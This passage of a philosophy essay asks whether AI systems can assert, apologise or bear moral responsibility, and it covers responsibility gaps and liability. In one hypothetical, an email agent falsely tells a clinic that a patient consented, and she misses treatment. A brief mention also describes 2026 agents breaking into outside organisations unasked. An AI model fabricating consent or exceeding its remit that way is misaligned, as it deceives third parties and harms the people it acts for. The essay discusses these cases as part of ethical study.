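2. It can belong to someone in this way only if it makes sense to imagine that person feeling remorse for it.
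3. Ethical advice carries weight only if the adviser has moral authority, which depends on the life the adviser has led.
4. Machines don't have lives, faces or bodies that would make sense of remorse or moral authority.
5. So machines can't make ethical decisions, and can advise on them only in the way a book can.

Sparrow supports the first step with a story about Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors continue treatment, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. If they stop, his father's organs could save three people. Adam asks an app that predicts what a panel of ethicists would say, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly. Brian uses an app to work out his mortgage payments, and if it is wrong, he can tell himself that he acted sensibly on the best information he had. Adam can't console himself this way, because any remorse he feels will be about his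 own decision.

The story gives good reason to think Adam remains responsible. But, as Sparrow accepts, he would also remain responsible if he had asked a wise friend, so the first step doesn't show anything specific to machines. Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the story to make this clearer. In her version, Adam is too distressed to decide and consults Hal, an AI that has observed him long enough to predict most of his choices. He knows he will have to live with the result. Gogoshin doesn't think he deserves criticism for asking Hal. She admits, though, that Hal may have no values of its own and may only be helping Adam apply his.

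On moral authority, Sparrow says that the same words can be profound from a moral exemplar and banal on a tea towel. Gogoshin replies that she might read the tea towel, think about it and decide to live by it. She is right about advice that people can assess for themselves. If the assistant points out that the mother may want to say goodbye to her brother, the son can see why this matters without knowing anything about the assistant's past. But when a neighbour who hid her own father's illness says, "You'll regret it," the son can't check that, and he believes her partly because she has lived with the consequences. An assistant can usefully tell him that many people report such regret, but it can't offer its own experience as an example.

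Sparrow argues that it makes no sense to attribute remorse to a machine, so he doesn't have to show that every machine feels nothing. He argues that we learn to tell remorse from, say, irritation at being caught by attending to people's faces, voices and bodies. He thinks no amount of output from a machine could establish that difference, so the word "remorse" has no use when applied to one. Véliz reaches a similar conclusion from the claim that moral agents must be sentient.

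However, real remorse differs from pretence in later behaviour as well as in the face. If a man writes a moving letter of apology and then does the same thing again, we conclude that he wasn't sorry. Researchers could look for a similar difference in machines. One system might only produce apologetic sentences, while another might have an internal state that arises when it learns it has hurt someone, lasts beyond the conversation and makes it more careful with other people. Sparrow could deny that this state is remorse, but there would still be a real difference between the two systems.

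Gogoshin also suggests that a machine might notice what matters morally, and be moved by it, without being able to feel remorse. This would help explain how a machine could act well, but it does less to show that reproaching the machine would make sense.

### Whether a machine can assert anything

A later paper, *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025), argues that a machine that can't answer for its conduct can't even make a claim. It takes its account of assertion from the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that to assert something is to commit yourself to defending it. If you say that a wire is pure copper, you should accept that it conducts electricity, and you can't also call it aluminium. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire without knowing that this is a reason to leave. On his view, the child can't really mean it, and neither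 can a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red, even if it never makes a mistake.

The argument has three steps:

1. To assert something is to take responsibility for defending it.
2. Machines can't be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines can't assert anything, and what they produce isn't testimony.

Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to a parrot's squawks and say the outputs "lack conceptual content altogether." If they are right, the consequences extend beyond blame. An assistant that wrote "She has a claim to know" would not have judged or explained anything, so it would have none of Hills's six abilities, and every test of its moral reasoning would have scored text without conceptual content.

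The weak point is that "responsible" seems to change meaning between the first two steps. In the first, it means being ready to give reasons for a claim, accept what follows from it and withdraw it if the reasons fail. In the second, as Sparrow understands it, it means being a suitable target for punishment and capable of remorse. A man who has never felt remorse can still assert that the station is on the left. If the son objects that the letter says "suspected" and not "confirmed", an assistant can check, withdraw its claim and revise the advice based on it. This may fall short of full responsibility, but it is much closer than a parrot's squawk to what Brandom describes.

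Brandom himself could object to this. He thinks commitments exist only among people who recognise each other's authority to challenge them, and a speaker who loses that recognition has lost something. An assistant that will forget the conversation by tomorrow has little to lose. But this objection is about the assistant's standing among other speakers, so it needs its own argument and doesn't follow from the fact that nobody can punish a machine.

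Sparrow and Flenady also rely on a connection between meaning and action. They point out that ChatGPT could report that something red isn't green, but couldn't stop at a red light or take the blame for failing to. The point about stopping no longer applies to every system, because an agent with tools can conclude that a file contains a virus and then leave it unopened.

They concede that a machine's output can count as evidence. Someone who finds that a parrot or a photocell responds reliably to red things can infer from its response that something red is nearby. They also accept that a long record of reliability, observed by someone with good judgement, may justify relying on a machine that nobody can fully explain, but they add that the human being then has to vouch for its output. A receptionist who reads the assistant's translation to the mother has vouched for it, and "the machine said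 so" may excuse a mistake but doesn't justify what she said.

The objections don't refute that part of the argument. If a friend tells you something that turns out to be false, you can complain that he gave you his word. A reliable instrument gives you only evidence, so if an assistant is just an instrument, people who rely on it can't accuse it of breaking its word.

### Moral action without responsibility

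Floridi and Sanders could accept much of what Sparrow says, because they separate morality from responsibility. Their example is search-and-rescue dogs. People praise the dogs, but it would be wrong to hold them morally responsible, because the search is a game to them. The dogs are still a source of good, and a machine can likewise be a source of good or evil. If it does harm, the suitable responses are to monitor and modify it, disconnect it or delete it.

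People have a reason to evaluate a machine's conduct even when they can't find anyone to blame. But responses such as deleting an agent belong to Strawson's objective attitude, since they protect anyone it might harm next without asking it to justify itself.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* objects that an agent that looks autonomous to a user may not look that way to its designer. If a fixed table controls everything the agent does, the agent isn't a moral agent and its designer bears full responsibility. Language models are hard to fit into this view. A model's parameters usually stay fixed after release, much like the table, but nobody wrote them one by one, and the developer can't tell from reading them what the model will say to the son.

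*Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) sets out ten criteria for such opaque systems, including agreement with widely accepted moral principles, sensitivity to context, willingness to accept correction and the ability to give a satisfactory explanation. Brophy calls a system that meets them morally competent, though in May's terms this is moral performance. He even accepts explanations that a system makes up afterwards, as long as they justify the action. A person who defended an action with good reasons that played no part in the decision would be insincere.

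Brophy doesn't really disagree with Sparrow, because he assumes that these systems have no moral agency and leaves questions of blame aside, saying only that designers, companies or regulators are probably culpable. A bus company may well be able to use his criteria to judge whether a driverless bus is good enough to carry passengers, but the criteria can't settle whom an injured passenger should reproach.

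### Companies as a test case

People often blame companies, even though companies feel nothing. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry criticised sloppiness at every level of the company that ran the ferry. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who discusses the disaster, argues that a group can be responsible in its own right, so blaming it is not just a way of blaming its members.

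Part of his case is that a group's decision can differ from what its members think. Suppose three managers at the mother's clinic must decide whether to accept instructions from patients' AI agents. They agree to accept them only if the messages are usually accurate and staff would catch the inaccurate ones.

| | Are the messages usually accurate? | Would staff catch the errors? | Should the clinic accept them? |
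|--|--|--|--|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the clinic votes on each question and follows the answers, it will accept the messages, although two of the three managers think it shouldn't. If a patient comes to harm, the clinic has to answer for it, even though each of those two can fairly say that the policy went against their judgement.

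Pettit holds that a responsible agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to act on its judgement. None of these conditions is a feeling. If they are sufficient, a machine could also be responsible by meeting them, and Christian List has compared groups and AI systems in this respect.

A sceptic can reply that companies have feelings through their members. When people blame the ferry company, its directors and crew may feel ashamed and insist on indicator lights for the doors. A machine has no members to feel anything. A company's members can also overturn what its founders wanted, whereas a machine may be stuck with whatever its designers gave it. So companies are good evidence that the thing we blame need not itself feel remorse, but not that blame would make sense if nobody involved could feel it.

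### Whose goals an agent pursues

Another reason to doubt that machines can answer for their actions is that they may not have goals of their own. In a 2025 article in *AI and Ethics*, however, Frank Martela of Aalto University argues that agents built on language models can have what he calls functional free will. A system has it if we can explain its behaviour well only by assuming that it has goals, faces real alternatives and controls what it does through its intentions. It doesn't have to be free from physical causes.

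One of his examples is Voyager, an agent that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. Voyager looked at its situation, set itself a task such as making a pickaxe, wrote a program to carry it out, and saved the programs that worked. To predict what it would do next, it was much more useful to ask what it was trying to make than to inspect billions of parameters.

Critics answer that an agent's sub-goals mean nothing apart from human aims. Voyager's developers had told it to discover as many different things as possible, and a pickaxe was worth making only because it served that aim. Keshet makes a closely related complaint that models don't own their outputs as commitments.

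Getting your aims from somebody else doesn't usually excuse you. A hired killer has no quarrel with his victim, and every step he takes serves his client's purpose, but he is still a murderer. As Gogoshin points out, people's values also come at least partly from outside them. A standard answer is that these values count as their own if they endorse them on reflection.

The killer is to blame because he could have assessed the job and refused it. An assistant can also refuse the son, and the agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 did things nobody had asked for, so machines don't always just pass on human aims. The critics make a better point about reflection. A person can spend years finding out that she no longer believes what her parents taught her, but most models don't carry anything over from one conversation to the next, and if their values change, it is usually because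 a developer has retrained them.

Even if Martela is right, functional free will is not enough for answerability. A cat stalking a bird has a goal, alternatives and control over its movements, but we don't think it owes anyone an explanation for what it does. Martela himself treats free will as only one condition of moral responsibility.

### An agent that apologises

Suppose the son gives an agent access to his email and asks it to keep track of his mother's hospital appointments. The agent tells the clinic that she has agreed to let her son receive her letters, though she hasn't. The clinic sends him a letter moving her treatment to an earlier date. He is abroad and doesn't read it, so she misses two sessions. When she finds out, the agent writes to her. It says that it claimed her consent without asking her, that she missed treatment as a result, and that the letters were hers to receive.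 It doesn't blame the clinic or the son, and it has already asked the clinic to correct her record and find her an earlier date.

The agent's apology to the mother is a good one. For Strawson, asking for forgiveness involves admitting that the attitude behind an action deserved resentment, and giving up that attitude for the future. We can partly check whether the agent has given it up. Suppose that the agent invented a patient's consent in 12 of 100 simulated cases before the apology, and that fresh copies of it still do so in 12 of 100 afterwards. Then the agent gave up the attitude in that one conversation at most. If the developer retrains the model and the number falls to 1, the developer has made the change, not the agent.

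The accounts differ on what the apology lacks. None of their authors discusses this case, so the table applies their views to it.

| Account | What the apology lacks | Who answers for the harm |
|--|--|--|
| Strawson | An attitude to the mother that she could resent and the agent could give up | Anyone whose conduct showed too little regard for her |
| Sparrow | A life in which remorse would make sense | The designers, the users or both |
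| Sparrow and Flenady | A speaker who can stand behind the words "I was wrong" | Whoever vouched for the agent |
| Floridi and Sanders | Responsibility, though the agent was the source of the wrong | People, while the agent can be modified or deleted |
| Brophy | Possibly nothing, if the agent's later conduct improves | Designers, companies or regulators |
| Pettit, applied to machines | Control by its own judgement, if tests show that this is missing | The agent too, if it has that control |
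| Martela | Whatever responsibility requires besides free will | People, until machines meet the other conditions |

On any of these accounts, the mother may reasonably value the apology, because it gives her accurate information about what happened and what is being done about it. Her son and the clinic would be mistaken to treat it as a substitute for their own apologies.

### Where responsibility falls

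If the agent can't be responsible for the false message, perhaps nobody is. Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces it to the fact that neither users nor developers fully control what an autonomous agent does. Many people and instructions may also contribute to one action. The gap can matter greatly in medicine and war, which many people think are permissible only if we can say who is responsible, as *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) notes.

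*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a "mirage". On this view, a system that can't respond to norms bears no responsibility, so all of it stays with the people who design, deploy and operate the system. This view fits the mother's case fairly well. The son gave an agent access to her affairs without asking her. The developer may have known that its agents sometimes invent facts to finish a task. The clinic changed her record without calling her. Each can answer for a different failure, even without having foreseen the exact message.

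But nobody chose to lie to the clinic, and needing a culprit doesn't make anyone guilty of that lie. Sparrow and Flenady worry about the same injustice when people have to answer for claims they couldn't verify. If all three had taken every reasonable precaution, the missed sessions would be closer to an accident. The mother might still deserve compensation, but that is a separate matter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns, people often confuse responsibility with liability, and focusing on who must pay neglects the question of who should explain what happened.

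The law can make someone pay without proof that they were careless. Under vicarious liability, an employer takes on an employee's share of the fault. In a Pennsylvania case, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% put the employer past the 60% threshold at which it could have to pay the full damages. Courts could treat the deployer of an AI agent the same way. The European Union is also extending strict liability, which doesn't depend on negligence, to AI products released from 9 December 2026.

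Without such rules, some of the blame may fall on the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI. Of the 190 who passed the checks on both of their cases, 36% gave the AI itself some of the fault in at least one. The researchers then told the participants that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. If a juror only spreads the AI's share in proportion, each party's new share should be

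new share = 100 × old share ÷ (100 − AI's old share)

One participant's answers, about an AI that leaked a manuscript, show how far people can depart from this:

| | Victim | Company deploying the AI | User | AI |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company took on the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If every share grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

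The company's share of the blame fell, even though the AI it had deployed could no longer be blamed. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user received blame that would otherwise have gone to the company. That figure overstates the problem because it counts ordinary proportional sharing as a shift. Measured against proportional sharing, 27% of answers moved blame away from the company. Some of those changes may reflect the inconsistency we would expect from anyone who answers the same question twice.

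Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and believing that everyday AI systems plan or feel. So jurors can blame a machine without believing it has a mind. In the mother's case, a juror might first blame the agent and then, on learning that this isn't allowed, decide that the mother should have called the clinic herself.

Some agents may have no identifiable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses what should happen when such an agent does harm, for example when people still rely on it after its owner has disappeared. Legislators could require every agent to have a registered guardian, or give it its own legal status and fund, as a company has. The mother could then claim the cost of her missed treatment from the fund, but without a guardian she would still have nobody to ask why the clinic was told that she had agreed.
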